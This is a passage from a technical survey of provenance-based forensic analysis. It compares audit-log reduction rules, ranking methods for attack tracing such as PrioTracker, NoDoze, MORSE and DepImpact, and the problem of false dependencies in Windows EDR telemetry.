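The first condition preserves backward traces and the second preserves forward traces. CPR merges the reads at times 3 and 4 into one event that covers both times. It keeps the read at time 6 separate because P wrote to B at time 5, and it keeps P's two writes to B separate because P read A between them.

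### Preserving dependence across the whole graph

CPR cannot reduce the log of a program that alternates between reading A and writing B thousands of times, even though A never changes. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes two rules that handle this case by using information beyond the two objects involved.

Call u an ancestor of v at time t if a backward trace from v at time t reaches u. A reduced graph preserves **full dependence** if:

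- every object has the same ancestors at every moment as in the original graph, and
- a forward trace from any object reaches the same objects, provided it starts at time 0 or at a moment when the object gained a new ancestor.

Hossain and colleagues restrict the starting times because an object can become compromised only when something new reaches it. In the example, the read at time 6 gives P no new ancestor and the write at time 7 gives B none, so the rule removes both, along with the read at time 4. A forward trace from P starting at time 6 could then miss B, but one starting at time 3, when P gained its last ancestor, still finds it.

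Their second rule preserves only **source dependence**. A source is an object with no incoming events, such as a network connection or a file that existed before logging began. The rule requires that every object keep the same sources among its ancestors at every moment. A forward trace from a source therefore reaches the same objects as before the reduction.

This allows event 11 to be removed. Q's write adds no new source to B, which already depends, through P, on A and the shell's sources. A backward trace from B still finds A but no longer finds Q. If Q were the intruder's program, an investigator who traced forward from Q would miss B. She could find B by tracing back to Q's sources and then forward from them, but the graph would show only P writing to B. Inam and colleagues describe the rule as keeping enough events to find every object's ancestors, which is a stronger guarantee than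 the definition provides.

Checking every path through a large graph would take too long, so Hossain and colleagues split each object into versions. The simplest scheme creates a new version whenever an object receives data, which gave about 26 versions per object in their tests. They avoid most of these versions by skipping an event if the latest version of its source already has a link to the destination. They also reuse a version if nothing has yet flowed out of it. The two rules left about 1.3 versions per object under full dependence, and a laptop could process 860,000 events per second.

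Across five datasets, full dependence reduced the number of events 7-fold on average and source dependence 9.2-fold. A reimplementation of CPR reduced it 1.8-fold. For five attacks in two of the datasets, backward and forward analysis gave the same results with either rule as without reduction.

These results depend on what counts as a new source. Hossain and colleagues treat everything that arrives from one network address and port within about ten minutes as one source. If an attacker took over a website during those ten minutes, the reduced log might not separate what the site sent before the takeover from what it sent after.

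### Giving up some accuracy

Some programs rapidly alternate between reading and writing many files, for example to check every device attached to a computer. Xu and colleagues designed a second rule, process-centric causality approximation reduction (PCAR), for these bursts. In their tests, it applied to any process with more than 20 events in five seconds. PCAR ignores the order of events within the burst but still checks the order of data entering or leaving it.

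If P's events were part of such a burst, PCAR would merge its three reads of A and its two writes to B. Full dependence would give the same result here, but PCAR would merge the writes even if P had read an unrelated file between them. Someone investigating the first write would then see that file as a possible cause, so the reduction would add a false dependency.

This rarely happened when Xu and colleagues traced backward from 20,000 random events. PCAR added false connections to 45 of the traces, compared with 2,778 when they merged all similar events within ten seconds without checking for dependencies. An attacker could deliberately trigger PCAR by generating a burst, but Xu and colleagues argue that the errors would stay within one step of the busy process and that the burst would make the attack easier to notice.

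LogApprox (Michael, Mink et al., *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, 2020) groups a program's files if their names are at least 70% alike and their paths differ by at most one directory. It then replaces each group with a pattern and applies CPR as though the group were one file. The font files become font-0*.dat, so LogApprox merges events 1 and 2, as well as 3 and 4. It does not change process or network events. An intruder might still hide a file by giving it a name that fits an existing pattern, so LogApprox limits how general a pattern can be.

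Hassan and colleagues designed Winnower for groups of identical cloud programs. It learns a model of their shared behavior and sends a central monitor only the events that depart from that model. According to Hossain and colleagues, the model is detailed enough to detect an intrusion but not to investigate one, so each machine keeps its own full graph.

| Rule | Events saved in the example | Queries that keep their answers |
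|---|---|---|
| LogGC | 8, 9 | Traces from objects that still exist, unless the path used a closed connection |
| NodeMerge | 2 | Backward and forward traces, with merged files shown as a group |
| CPR | 4 | Backward and forward traces from any event |
| Full dependence | 4, 6, 7 | All backward traces, and forward traces from time 0 or the moment an object gains an ancestor |
| Source dependence | 4, 6, 7, 11 | Backward traces to sources, and forward traces from sources |
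| PCAR, during a burst | 4, 6, 7 | Traces that start outside the burst |
| LogApprox | 2, 4 | Traces through processes and connections, with similar files shown as one |
| Winnower | None, since it needs many similar runs | Checks for unusual behavior; other queries need the machine's own graph |

### When fewer false links mean a smaller log

Removing false dependencies can make a log easier to shrink. Lee reports in *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* that LogGC cuts storage by an order of magnitude. Hossain and colleagues point out that LogGC achieves this only with BEEP's execution units. The savings are modest with ordinary system logs, and in their data fewer than 3% of operations involved files that a program later deleted.

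ProTracer depends on units even more, because it stores input labels with every write. Without units, the earlier process with 225 rounds could need 25,425 labels, while an ordinary log would hold 450 events. When Hossain and colleagues tried ProTracer's method without units, the logs became more than ten times larger.

### Eight techniques on the same data

Designers usually test their reduction methods on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. Inam and colleagues therefore rebuilt eight techniques and ran them on the same logs. The eight were the first seven in the table above and a version of Winnower adapted to single processes.

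The logs came from Transparent Computing, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its exercises, teams recorded activity on computers while attackers broke into them and documented their own actions. Inam and colleagues used Linux logs from the third exercise, in 2018, and the fifth, in 2019. Two recording systems, Theia and Trace, each produced one dataset per exercise, and the four datasets ranged from 6.9 to 252 GB.

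Source dependence did best, cutting total log size by 87.3%. All eight techniques together cut it by 90.7%, only slightly more, because they mostly removed the same events. LogGC and NodeMerge did poorly by themselves but added the most to source dependence, since they target different events. LogGC was also at a disadvantage because the datasets omitted many of the events that show when a process ends or a file closes.

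Gzip, a standard compression program, cut the logs by 95.6% without losing any data, which was more than all the reduction techniques combined. "Hybrid compression" in the table is a graph compression method that can unpack one path at a time.

| Method | Size reduction | Days of logs in the space of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight techniques | 10.8-fold | 32 |
| Gzip | 22.8-fold | 68 |
| All eight techniques, then hybrid compression | 22.1-fold | 66 |
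| All eight techniques, then gzip | 185.4-fold | 556 |

Reduction and gzip together shrank the logs by a factor fairly close to 246, the figure expected if they removed entirely separate kinds of redundancy. This suggests that much of what the reduction rules remove isn't the kind of repetition that gzip exploits.

Gzip slows searches because an investigator has to unpack the whole file first. Inam and colleagues ran 500 backward traces on 15% of one dataset. A trace took an average of 0.0004 seconds with uncompressed data, 0.006 seconds with hybrid compression and 0.58 seconds with gzip. The delay would grow with the size of the log, so gzip suits old logs better than those an investigator needs during an attack.

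### The same rule on different programs

The averages hide large differences between programs. The table shows the share of each program's events that five of the techniques removed. Fluxbox is a Linux window manager, and Xvnc4 provides remote access to a desktop.

| Program and dataset | LogGC | CPR | Source dependence | PCAR | LogApprox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluxbox, 2018 Theia | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2% | 92% |
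| Firefox, 2018 Theia | 13% | 15% | 96% | 37% | 56% |
| Firefox, 2018 Trace | 2% | 10% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Bash, 2019 Theia | <1% | 75% | 97% | 93% | 3% |
| Xvnc4, 2019 Trace | 0% | 72% | >99% | >99% | <1% |

Even for Firefox, the reduction depended on the dataset. In the 2018 Trace logs, Firefox produced 76% of all events, and source dependence removed only 21% of them. Those logs contain an unusually large share of process events, while most reduction rules target read and write events.

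Xu and colleagues saw similar variation on 31 office computers. On Linux, CPR removed 70% of browser events but only 31% of those from background system services, which tend to work in bursts. Adding PCAR raised the figure for these services to 82%. Even with both rules, the reduction for databases was only 33%. An organization therefore has to test the rules on its own logs to find out how much space it would save.

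### How much evidence survives

Michael and colleagues proposed three measures of what a reduced log keeps. The first is the share of all events that remain. If E is the set of original events and E′ the set after reduction, it equals

1 − |E ∖ E′| / |E|.

The second counts only events that carry a distinct flow of information by CPR's standard. The third counts only those that belong to an attack and don't also occur in normal activity.

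The researchers staged six attacks, and two members of the team labeled the relevant events by hand. In the most extreme result, one technique shrank the log by 93.7% but kept only 7.3% of the attack evidence. LogApprox kept all the evidence by the third measure and cut the two larger test logs by 65% and 42%.

An investigator can still get the right answer from a log with a low score. By CPR's standard, ten of the eleven example events are distinct. Full dependence keeps eight of those ten and scores 80%, yet every backward trace gives the same result as before the reduction. The way the measures are defined also favors certain methods. The second measure uses CPR's own standard, and the third ignores the ordinary file activity that LogApprox was built to merge.

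### What happens to automatic detection

Security teams also use these logs to detect attacks, which may require details that tracing an attack doesn't. Inam and colleagues tested this with DeepLog, which learns the normal sequence of log entries and flags departures from it. They used only the 2018 Theia dataset because training on the others would have taken too many resources. They divided the log into one-second windows and checked which windows with attack activity DeepLog flagged.

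| Log | Size reduction | Attack windows found | False alarms | Total windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreduced | None | 27 of 31 (87%) | 24 | 48,308 |
| CPR | 22% | 25 of 31 (81%) | 29 | 48,308 |
| PCAR | 37% | 25 of 31 (81%) | 29 | 48,308 |
| LogApprox | 61% | 23 of 30 (77%) | 47 | 11,492 |
| Full dependence | 90% | 4 of 28 (14%) | 63 | 5,317 |
| Source dependence | 92% | 4 of 28 (14%) | 78 | 5,210 |

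The declines under CPR and PCAR are only two windows each, too few to mean much. The fall from 27 detections to 4 is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one dataset with about 30 attack windows. The tests also differ somewhat, because the stronger rules left most of the windows empty, including three with attack activity. DeepLog ran with settings chosen for complete logs, so different settings might have recovered some of the lost detections.

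Two graph-based detectors were affected less. StreamSpot's scores were 0.52 for the attack and 0.08 for normal activity on the full log, and 0.44 and 0.25 after source dependence reduction. Of the paths ProvDetector had ranked most suspicious, 55% remained. Both still detected the attack, but Inam and colleagues had given them one graph containing only attack activity and one containing only normal activity. Telling those apart is easier than finding an attack in a mixed log.

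DeepLog's results don't contradict the guarantees for full and source dependence, which cover traces but not the order or frequency of events. A detector that follows the flow of information can do well on the same reduced data. Hossain and colleagues' earlier system, SLEUTH, marks untrusted and confidential data and tracks where it goes. It originally identified 174 of the 176 objects involved in eight attack campaigns, and it gave the same results when they reran it with either kind of reduction. Organizations that reduce their logs therefore need to check each detector they use, even if the reduction preserves every trace.

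### Storing everything in less space

Ying, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DEHYDRATOR*, object to pruning because nobody knows in advance which details a future task will need. Ransomware detection, for example, relies on a program's pattern of reading and writing files, and a reduction rule may treat many of those events as redundant. Fei, Li and colleagues (2021) had already built a system called SEAL that compresses the graph while still allowing searches. DEHYDRATOR goes further in three steps:

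1. It replaces long or repeated values with short ones. If the earliest timestamp is 1522706824, it stores 1522706865 as 41.
2. It combines all the incoming events for each object into one record, sorted so that repeated operations and times appear only once.
3. It trains a neural network to reproduce these records on request and stores a table of corrections for the network's mistakes.

On seven datasets with more than a billion log entries in total, DEHYDRATOR reduced storage by 84.55%, or about 6.5-fold. This is less than gzip achieved on the DARPA logs, though the data differ and DEHYDRATOR's records remain searchable. DEHYDRATOR is lossless only for the graph it stores, which contains each event's type and time and the objects the event connects, with their names and types. Any other detail in the raw log is lost unless an administrator adds it.

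Pruning also remains in use. *CLIProv* (2025) describes a detection system that keeps only the last step when a program works through nested directories. *OMNISEC* (2025), which also describes a detection system, discusses CPR, PCAR and the two dependence rules as ways to reduce the events a detector has to examine.

In one dataset that Ying and colleagues mention, a backward trace from a leaked file includes more than a million events. DEHYDRATOR can store those events in less space, but an investigator still has to work out which ones mattered.

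## Ranking and discounting links during an investigation

Ranking methods keep the coarse graph from ordinary system-call logs and use clues such as rarity, timing and data amounts to decide which links to follow. They don't need the advance preparation that execution partitioning and taint tracking require, and they discount false links, which log reduction mostly leaves in place. Low-ranked events stay in the log, so an investigator can return to them, unlike events deleted by a reduction rule. But these clues are weaker than evidence from inside a program, so an investigator may follow a link that carried no data or overlook a true link that looks routine.

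Suppose a user downloads a program from a malicious site and runs it. The program writes file X, which an administrator later finds suspicious.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The browser receives data from news site N |
| 5 | The browser receives data from malicious site S and writes file D |
| 6 | The browser updates its settings file C |
| 10 | Program Q reads font file G |
| 20 | The user runs D, which becomes process M |
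| 21 | M reads font file G |
| 22 | M writes file X |
| 30 | A backup program copies X to Y |
| 40 | An indexing program reads Y and writes index Z |

Under the conservative rule, a backward trace from X reaches M, D, G, the browser and both sites. A forward trace from site S reaches the browser, C, D, M, X, the backup program, Y, the indexing program and Z. On a real machine, the forward trace would also reach everything that later read C, Y or Z.

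### Searching rare events first

Much of the activity a tracer finds is routine, even though it follows from the attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Timely Causality Analysis for Enterprise Security*, give the example of an insider who collects confidential documents on a server, packs them into one file, copies it to a desktop computer and uploads it from there. The copying also makes the desktop's login service run a long series of small commands, many of them to update the welcome message. An ordinary tracer may spend minutes or hours on these commands before it reaches the upload.

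Their system, PrioTracker, changes the order of the search. It keeps a queue of events and repeats three steps until the queue is empty or a time limit runs out:

1. Take the event with the highest priority and add it to the graph.
2. Find the events that depend on it.
3. Give each of those events a priority and put it in the queue.

PrioTracker computes priority as a weighted combination of several features. One is how rarely the same event occurs on the organization's other computers, which PrioTracker looks up in a shared database. Another is fanout, the number of further events a node leads to. High fanout lowers the priority because routine work often comes in large batches. PrioTracker sets the weights by hill climbing, repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction finds more rare events before the deadline.

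In the example, a forward trace from site S soon has two events in its queue, the browser's write to D and its update of C. If browsers throughout the company update their settings all day and none has ever written D, PrioTracker follows D first. It can then reach M and X before exploring C.

Liu and colleagues tested PrioTracker on 54 Linux and 96 Windows machines that produced 2.5 billion events in a week. Across eight attack cases, it found attack events that existing trackers missed and cut analysis time by up to two orders of magnitude. But with unlimited time, it would return the same graph as an ordinary tracer, including the false links.

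### Scoring a whole path

A single event often isn't enough to tell an attack from routine work. In *NODOZE*, Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) simulated a WannaCry ransomware infection in which two alerts looked almost identical. In both, a program made an unusual connection to another machine in the company. One program was malware that a front-desk worker had mistaken for a PDF reader, and the other was a diagnostic script that a technician had run because the worker's computer had become slow.

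NoDoze compares the events before and after each alert. It keeps a database of how often each kind of event has occurred in the company, gives every event in the graph an anomaly score, and combines the scores along paths. After the malware's connection, the Windows print service started a program that read and wrote many files, which had never happened in the company before. The technician's script ran common diagnostic tools, and its output went to common text utilities. The malware's alert therefore received a much higher score.

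NoDoze then keeps only the most anomalous part of the graph. The print service had opened 130 network connections, but the final graph shows only the encryption program. Of the many sites that Internet Explorer had contacted, it shows two rare ones, including the malicious site. Hassan and colleagues call this behavioral execution partitioning, although NoDoze doesn't identify which connection supplied the malware. It treats popular sites as harmless and drops them, so the graph could omit the true source of an attack that came through one.

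The main test of NoDoze used a billion events from five days at the research company NEC Labs America. A commercial detector had raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from simulated attacks and malware and the rest were false. NoDoze ranked the true alerts above the false ones, and with a cutoff score it would have removed 84% of the false alarms. Its graphs were about 100 times smaller than those of ordinary tracers.

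Running time can still be a problem. Hassan and colleagues cite an estimate that most organizations receive 17,000 alerts a week, and Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) report in *Carbon Filter* that provenance-based triage can take over a minute per alert. At one minute each, a week's alerts would take 283 hours to process, so a company would have to analyze several at once or use a faster method to select which ones to analyze.

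### Letting suspicion fade

*Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, 2020) presents MORSE, which doesn't need a record of normal behavior. MORSE gives each process and file an integrity score from 0 (untrustworthy) to 1 (trustworthy) and treats anything below 0.5 as suspicious. A process that reads a file takes the lower of its own score and the file's. If the process appears harmless, MORSE then discounts the suspicion in two ways.

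**Attenuation** applies when the process writes. The file's new score is

min(process score + 0.2, file's old score).

**Decay** applies as time passes. If a process's score is v₀ after a read, then t seconds later it is

v(t) = 0.75 − (0.75 − v₀) × 2^(−t/0.25),

so the distance to 0.75 halves every quarter of a second. Scores already above 0.75 don't change.

A process that runs code from a suspicious file gets neither discount. Suppose data from site S has a score of 0, and every program except the browser, when it updates C, writes its output immediately after reading. A forward trace then produces these scores:

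| Object | Calculation | Score | Does the search continue from here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File D | 0 + 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Process M | Takes the score of D | 0.2 | Yes |
| File X | No discount, because M is suspicious | 0.2 | Yes |
| Copy Y | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Index Z | 0.4 + 0.2 | 0.6 | No |
| Settings file C | 0.70 after one second, + 0.2 | 0.90 | No |

MORSE may still show Z and C next to the programs that wrote them, but it doesn't trace what happened to them afterward.

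The discounts reflect how attackers take over programs. For malware to spread through the backup and indexing programs, X would have to exploit a flaw in the first and make it write a file that exploits a flaw in the second. Hossain and colleagues consider such a chain extremely unlikely. They also say an exploit usually succeeds or fails within 50 to 200 milliseconds, so a program that still behaves normally after that is probably safe.

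This reasoning is less convincing for other kinds of harm, because false or stolen data can pass through any number of programs without taking control of them. If X contained false records, index Z would contain them too, and an administrator cleaning up would want to know that.

A program started by a suspicious process is an intermediate case, because it may be harmless but the attacker chose its instructions. MORSE therefore adds only 0.1 when such a program writes, doubles the half-life of the decay, and caps the score the program can reach through decay at 0.45.

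Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on 13 attack instances from the DARPA exercises, in logs with 809 million events. The graphs were 35 times smaller on average and omitted no relevant nodes. The largest still had 1,988 nodes, down from 59,967. It came from a malicious login server that stayed in use until the end of the recording, so any of its later actions could have belonged to the attack. Limiting the trace to within ten minutes of the attack would have left 20 nodes.

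After loading the log into memory at about 100,000 events a second, MORSE took 69 milliseconds on average to produce each graph. It began to miss attacks when the researchers raised the attenuation above 0.2 or made the decay at least four times faster. They had chosen the settings by reasoning about exploits, but they checked them on the same logs they used for the results, so other organizations might need different values.

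### Passing weight back to the entry points

DepImpact starts from the suspicious event and estimates which of the trace's possible starting points contributed most to it. In 2022 Fang, Gao and colleagues, in *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation*, described three features that it calculates for each edge from u to v:

- **Data amount:** 1 / (|s − s₀| + 0.0001), where s is the amount of data on the edge and s₀ the amount in the suspicious event.
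- **Time:** ln(1 + 1/|t − t₀|), where t and t₀ are the times of the edge and the suspicious event in seconds.
- **Concentration:** the number of edges leaving v divided by the number entering it.

DepImpact sorts the edges into two groups with similar features, then finds the weighted sum of the three features that best separates the groups. It assumes that the smaller group contains the attack and gives that group the higher weights. Next, it divides each edge's weight by the total for all edges leaving the same node, so that the weights leaving a node add up to 1. Finally, it passes scores backward from the suspicious event:

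impact(u) = Σ impact(v) × weight(u → v),

where the sum covers every node v that u has an edge to. The two nodes in the suspicious event have an impact of 1.

In the example, M and X each start with an impact of 1. D leads only to M, so D also gets 1. Suppose the browser's edge to D has a weight of 0.8 and its edge to C has a weight of 0.2. Since C doesn't lead to X, the browser's impact is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If font file G's edge to M has a weight of 0.2 and its edge to Q has a weight of 0.8, G's impact is 0.2. Sites S and N each lead only to the browser, so both get 0.8.

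The scores correctly rank the sites above the font file, but they don't distinguish the malicious site from the news site. This is because each site has only one outgoing edge, and its weight is always 1, regardless of when the transfer happened or how much data it carried. The formula could therefore give the same score to all 225 connections into firefox in the phishing case.

The example also includes the edges to C and Q, which lead away from X. Fang and colleagues describe scoring only the backward trace, which would exclude them. But then every route would end at X and the weights leaving each node would still add up to 1, so every node would get an impact of 1. The rankings they report aren't all ties, so their program presumably differs from the published formula.

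After scoring, DepImpact traces forward from the highest-ranked starting points and keeps only the edges that also appear in the backward trace. It adds starting points one at a time and stops when the next one would enlarge the result by more than 1% of all edges.

The tests covered 15 attacks, ten staged by the researchers and five from the DARPA exercises, with about 150 million events in total. The average graph shrank from 1,080,305 edges to 234 without losing any edge the researchers had marked as critical. An attack had only about nine critical edges, so roughly 96% of the remaining edges were still irrelevant. True entry points had an average rank of 2.4. Building and analyzing a graph took almost seven minutes on average.

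Fang and colleagues ran versions of PrioTracker and NoDoze on the same attacks. On average, PrioTracker left 49,003 edges and lost two critical ones, while NoDoze left 16,778 and lost 1.5. The test is harsh on PrioTracker because the researchers turned its search priorities into a filter, which it wasn't designed to be. NoDoze was faster than DepImpact, at 144 seconds compared with 344 for the scoring alone.

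The tests provide less evidence about browsers. The researchers left out the DARPA phishing emails because clicks on links leave few traces in system logs. When they repeated one staged download with up to ten Firefox tabs open, DepImpact missed no critical edges, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

### Summarizing the graph by groups of processes

*DEPCOMM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) divides a graph into "communities" of processes that work on the same task, together with the files and connections they use. For example, if a malicious script started four programs to pack, compress, encrypt and upload a stolen file, these would form one community.

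DEPCOMM finds the communities by taking many random walks through the graph, using rules that steer each walk toward processes that have the same parent and share files. It then treats the walks as sentences and the processes as words, and applies a language-processing technique that gives similar vectors to words found in similar contexts. Processes with similar vectors go into the same community, and a process that takes part in two tasks can belong to both communities.

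Within each community, DEPCOMM merges repeated activity. In one case, a shell had started python 12 times and the editor vim 13 times to work on the same files, and merging reduced 108 edges to 33. DEPCOMM then ranks the paths that lead from the community's inputs to its outputs. Four features count equally:

- whether the path contains the suspicious event
- whether it begins or ends with a process
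- how rarely its file events occur in other communities
- how much of the community's time span it covers

In a data theft test case, DEPCOMM divided a graph of 4,039 edges into ten communities. An investigator could then identify 35 attack events by inspecting 53 nodes and eight paths.

Xu and colleagues tested DEPCOMM on 14 attacks with about 150 million events. They report that the summaries are about 70 times smaller than the original graphs, but this compares an average of 18.4 communities with the 1,302 nodes left after DEPCOMM had merged parallel edges and removed files that were never written to. The original graphs averaged 5,026 nodes and 546,191 edges. A more useful figure is the average of 89 events in the top two paths from every community, which is few enough for a person to read.

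An investigator still has to work out which communities belong to the attack. Xu and colleagues tried HOLMES, a system that matches activity to the typical stages of an intrusion, and it identified 35 of the 37 attack communities. In one of the two it missed, an employee had downloaded an altered program from the company's own server, so both the address and the file name looked trustworthy. The researchers point out that an investigator could have found both missed communities by following paths that connected them to others HOLMES had identified.

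DEPCOMM took 19 minutes per graph on average with 20 processes running in parallel. A single process would need about six times as long.

| Method | Test data | Result | Attack activity missed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrioTracker | 8 attacks, 2.5 billion events | Analysis up to about 100 times faster | 2 critical edges per attack when Fang and colleagues used it as a filter | Set by the investigator |
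| NoDoze | 364 alerts, 1 billion events | 84% fewer false alarms, graphs about 100 times smaller | 1.5 critical edges per attack in the tests by Fang and colleagues | 144 seconds for scoring in the same tests |
| MORSE | 13 attack instances, 809 million events | Graphs 35 times smaller | None at the chosen settings | 0.07 seconds, after loading the log |
| DepImpact | 15 attacks, 150 million events | 234 edges instead of 1,080,305 | None | 410 seconds |
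| DEPCOMM | 14 attacks, 150 million events | 89 events to read instead of 546,191 | 2 of 37 communities when HOLMES did the labeling | 1,149 seconds |

The reductions aren't comparable across rows, because each team started from different graphs and counted different things. The researchers staged or simulated most of the attacks that didn't come from the DARPA exercises.

### When an attack looks ordinary or takes its time

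These methods only work if attacks stand out. PrioTracker and NoDoze rely on how rare events are, and DepImpact relies on attack edges being few and different from the rest. One of the DARPA attacks shows how this can fail. The attackers logged in with a stolen password and ran ransomware named after ccleaner, a popular cleanup program that also goes through a user's files and deletes many of them. Soon after the attack, the user ran a backup that read the newly encrypted files, so harmless activity looked about as unusual as the attack.

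Hossain and colleagues argue that PrioTracker and NoDoze would struggle with this ransomware case, but they don't report testing either tool on it. MORSE reduced the graph from about 3,100 nodes to 39. It had marked the ransomware as suspicious because the file came from an unknown address, so the program's ordinary behavior didn't help the attackers.

Rare but harmless events cause the opposite error. In one of the attacks that Fang and colleagues staged, the search tool grep had seldom appeared in the records NoDoze used as its baseline for normal behavior. NoDoze therefore kept many of grep's edges, and its graph had 37,251 edges, compared with 809 for DepImpact. PrioTracker's graph had 114,614 because the attack ran through the shell bash, which has a very high fanout, and a filter loose enough to keep the attack also kept a lot of other activity.

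Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may know what is normal in a company and imitate it, or repeat an action until it no longer counts as rare. NoDoze offers some protection because it scores whole paths. An attacker can easily make one event look ordinary, but disguising every step from the break-in to the damage would be harder. Fang and colleagues exclude attacks made up entirely of normal-looking events from the scope of their work.

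Slow attacks weaken any method that relies on timing. In DepImpact's formula, an event one second before the suspicious one gets a time score of 0.69, an event an hour before gets about 0.0003, and one a day before gets about 0.00001. After a pause of a few hours, timing is almost no help in identifying which older events matter.

DepImpact partly compensates for this by using its other two features and by comparing an edge only with others that leave the same node. When Fang and colleagues used timing alone, the average rank of the true entry points worsened from 2.4 to 11.7. The longest recording they describe covered eight days, but some intrusions go unnoticed for months.

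A harmless program that holds untrusted data briefly before writing it can produce a file that MORSE treats as trustworthy. Hossain and colleagues reply that malware can't exploit this by itself, since suspicious processes get no discount. An attacker would need to find harmless programs that already pass data along this way, such as a scheduled backup. An investigator can also rerun the trace in a fraction of a second with weaker discounts, but this is a good safeguard only if they already suspect that part of the attack is missing.

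Attackers can also vary how much data they move or how many programs they use. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that spreading malicious content over several ordinary-looking writes could mislead DepImpact, and suggest running a separate trace from each write. DEPCOMM has trouble with attacks confined to a few processes, because such attacks leave few traces within and between communities. Xu and colleagues suggest protecting programs' memory better, which might prevent such an attack but wouldn't help investigate one.

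### Letting the analyst set the limits

An analyst can often recognize irrelevant activity that a fixed rule would misclassify. APTrace, built at NEC Labs (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2020), lets the analyst watch a backward trace grow, pause it, add a rule and continue. A query can limit the dates, computers, running time and path length. It can also exclude certain files or programs, or require paths to pass through a named process.

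Gui and colleagues first checked how often analysts would need such controls. They chose 200 events at random from the logs of 256 computers and traced each one backward with an ordinary tracer. About half the traces ran for more than 20 minutes, and 36% were still running at the two-hour limit. No single time limit suited them all, because the same number of minutes could produce fewer than ten nodes for one event and thousands for another.

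An ordinary tracer can also go a long time without showing anything new, because it searches the whole log for one event's causes before moving on. APTrace divides the past into k windows, each twice as long as the one after it. If the log covers a period T, the most recent window has length

T / (2^k − 1).

APTrace can divide 255 hours of logs into eight windows, searching the last hour first, then the two hours before that, then the previous four, and so on back to a window of 128 hours. This suits system logs because an event's causes tend to be recent. The average wait between updates fell from seven seconds to two, and the 99th percentile fell from 1,149 seconds to 19.

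Gui and colleagues also tested APTrace with human investigators. Six experienced security staff prepared five attacks, and two newly hired employees investigated them without knowing how or when they had happened. In one case, a program called java.exe had contacted an outside address. The investigators soon noticed that Excel, which appeared in the trace, might load many library files. They checked that nobody had tampered with these files and excluded them. A few minutes later they excluded a file-search tool, because the malware had probably used it but was unlikely to have come from it. The trace then led through Excel to a phishing email in Outlook.

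The investigators looked at about 140 events in ten minutes. Without the two exclusions, the graph had 30,750 nodes and took more than four hours to generate. For each of the five attacks, they used two or three rules and finished in five to ten minutes.

Some of the investigators' choices were risky. In another case, they excluded the Windows file manager after checking only the first 20 items connected to it. Gui and colleagues warn that excluding the file manager automatically would be dangerous because an attacker can hide malicious code inside it. The investigators meant this exclusion to be temporary and would have reversed it if they hadn't found the source.

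The test had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same two people would have done with an ordinary tracer or a ranking method such as NoDoze. It also measured only how quickly they reached the origin of an attack. They stopped once they found it, and nobody checked whether the activity they had excluded contained other parts of the intrusion.

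## Windows and commercial security sensors

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on detailed system-call logs, often from Linux. Few companies keep such logs. Companies usually run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software instead, which records a compact selection of events on each computer and raises an alert when events match a known attack pattern. Most workstations also run Windows, which had a share of about 70% in May 2025, while Linux had 4%. In February 2026, Liu, Inam and colleagues reported in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* that both differences, EDR records instead of system-call logs and Windows instead of Linux, add false dependencies.

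### What the sensor leaves out

Liu and colleagues compared a typical system-call log with the events recorded by Carbon Black Cloud XDR, a commercial EDR product. The registry in the table is the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings.

| Object | Events in both logs | Events only in the system-call log |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Open | Read, write, close |
| Network connections | Open | Send, receive, close |
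| Registry entries | Read, write | None |
| Processes | Start, exit, exchange messages | None |

This selection suits EDR software because its detection rules check whether a program accessed something, and rarely how often or in what order. But several earlier remedies need the missing events. For example, causality-preserving reduction compares the times of successive reads and writes, and DepImpact uses the amount of data transferred. Liu and colleagues conclude that such methods can't be applied to these records.

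They suspect that Carbon Black is close to the best case. CrowdStrike's product has 58 kinds of event for writing different types of file, but apparently none for reading a file or registry entry.

### A false dependency from three events

Suppose two processes, P1 and P2, open files A and B for reading and writing.

| Time | What happens | What the EDR log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 opens A | P1 accessed A |
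| 2 | P1 writes A | Nothing |
| 3 | P1 opens B | P1 accessed B |
| 4 | P1 reads B | Nothing |
| 5 | P2 opens A | P2 accessed A |
| 6 | P2 reads A | Nothing |

With the system-call log, a backward trace from P2 finds file A and then P1, which wrote A at time 2. The trace leaves out file B because P1 did not read B until time 4, after its last write to A.

The EDR log records only that P1 opened A at time 1 and B at time 3. P1 could have read B and then written to A again before P2 opened it, so an investigator must include B as a possible cause, even though nothing from B reached P2.

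Liu and colleagues handle this uncertainty by giving each edge a period instead of a single time. If a process opens a file at time t, data could flow between them at any moment from t onward. The period ends only if the log shows that the process exited. If P1 exits at time 7 and another program changes B at time 8, that change can't have reached A through P1. Exit times help little with browsers and servers that run for days.

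The resulting graph contains every flow that a graph built from system calls would, but also more false ones. The researchers had first tried treating each event as a single moment, using ATLASv2, an older set of Carbon Black records. Forward traces usually worked, but backward traces lost true causes because programs had kept using files long after opening them.

### Why Windows adds more links

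A Linux program gets many services directly from the kernel, which doesn't appear as a node in the graph. Analysts don't assume that each reply from the kernel depends on everything other programs have sent it. Windows provides many of the same services through ordinary processes, which programs contact by sending messages that the sensor logs. Under the conservative rule, a service's reply to one program depends on every earlier message that other programs sent to the service.

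Windows programs also clutter the graph by repeatedly looking up settings in the registry. Linux programs mostly keep settings in memory, where the log doesn't show their use. Most registry accesses carry no data from one process to another, so they add few false links between processes.

The table compares how many neighbors processes had in the study's network.

| Measure | Five Windows machines | One Linux server |
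|---|---|---|
| Processes linked to one major hub | Over 1,900 (a Windows service host) | 507 (the highest on the server) |
| Processes linked to the ten best-connected processes, in total | Over 13,000 | Under 600 |
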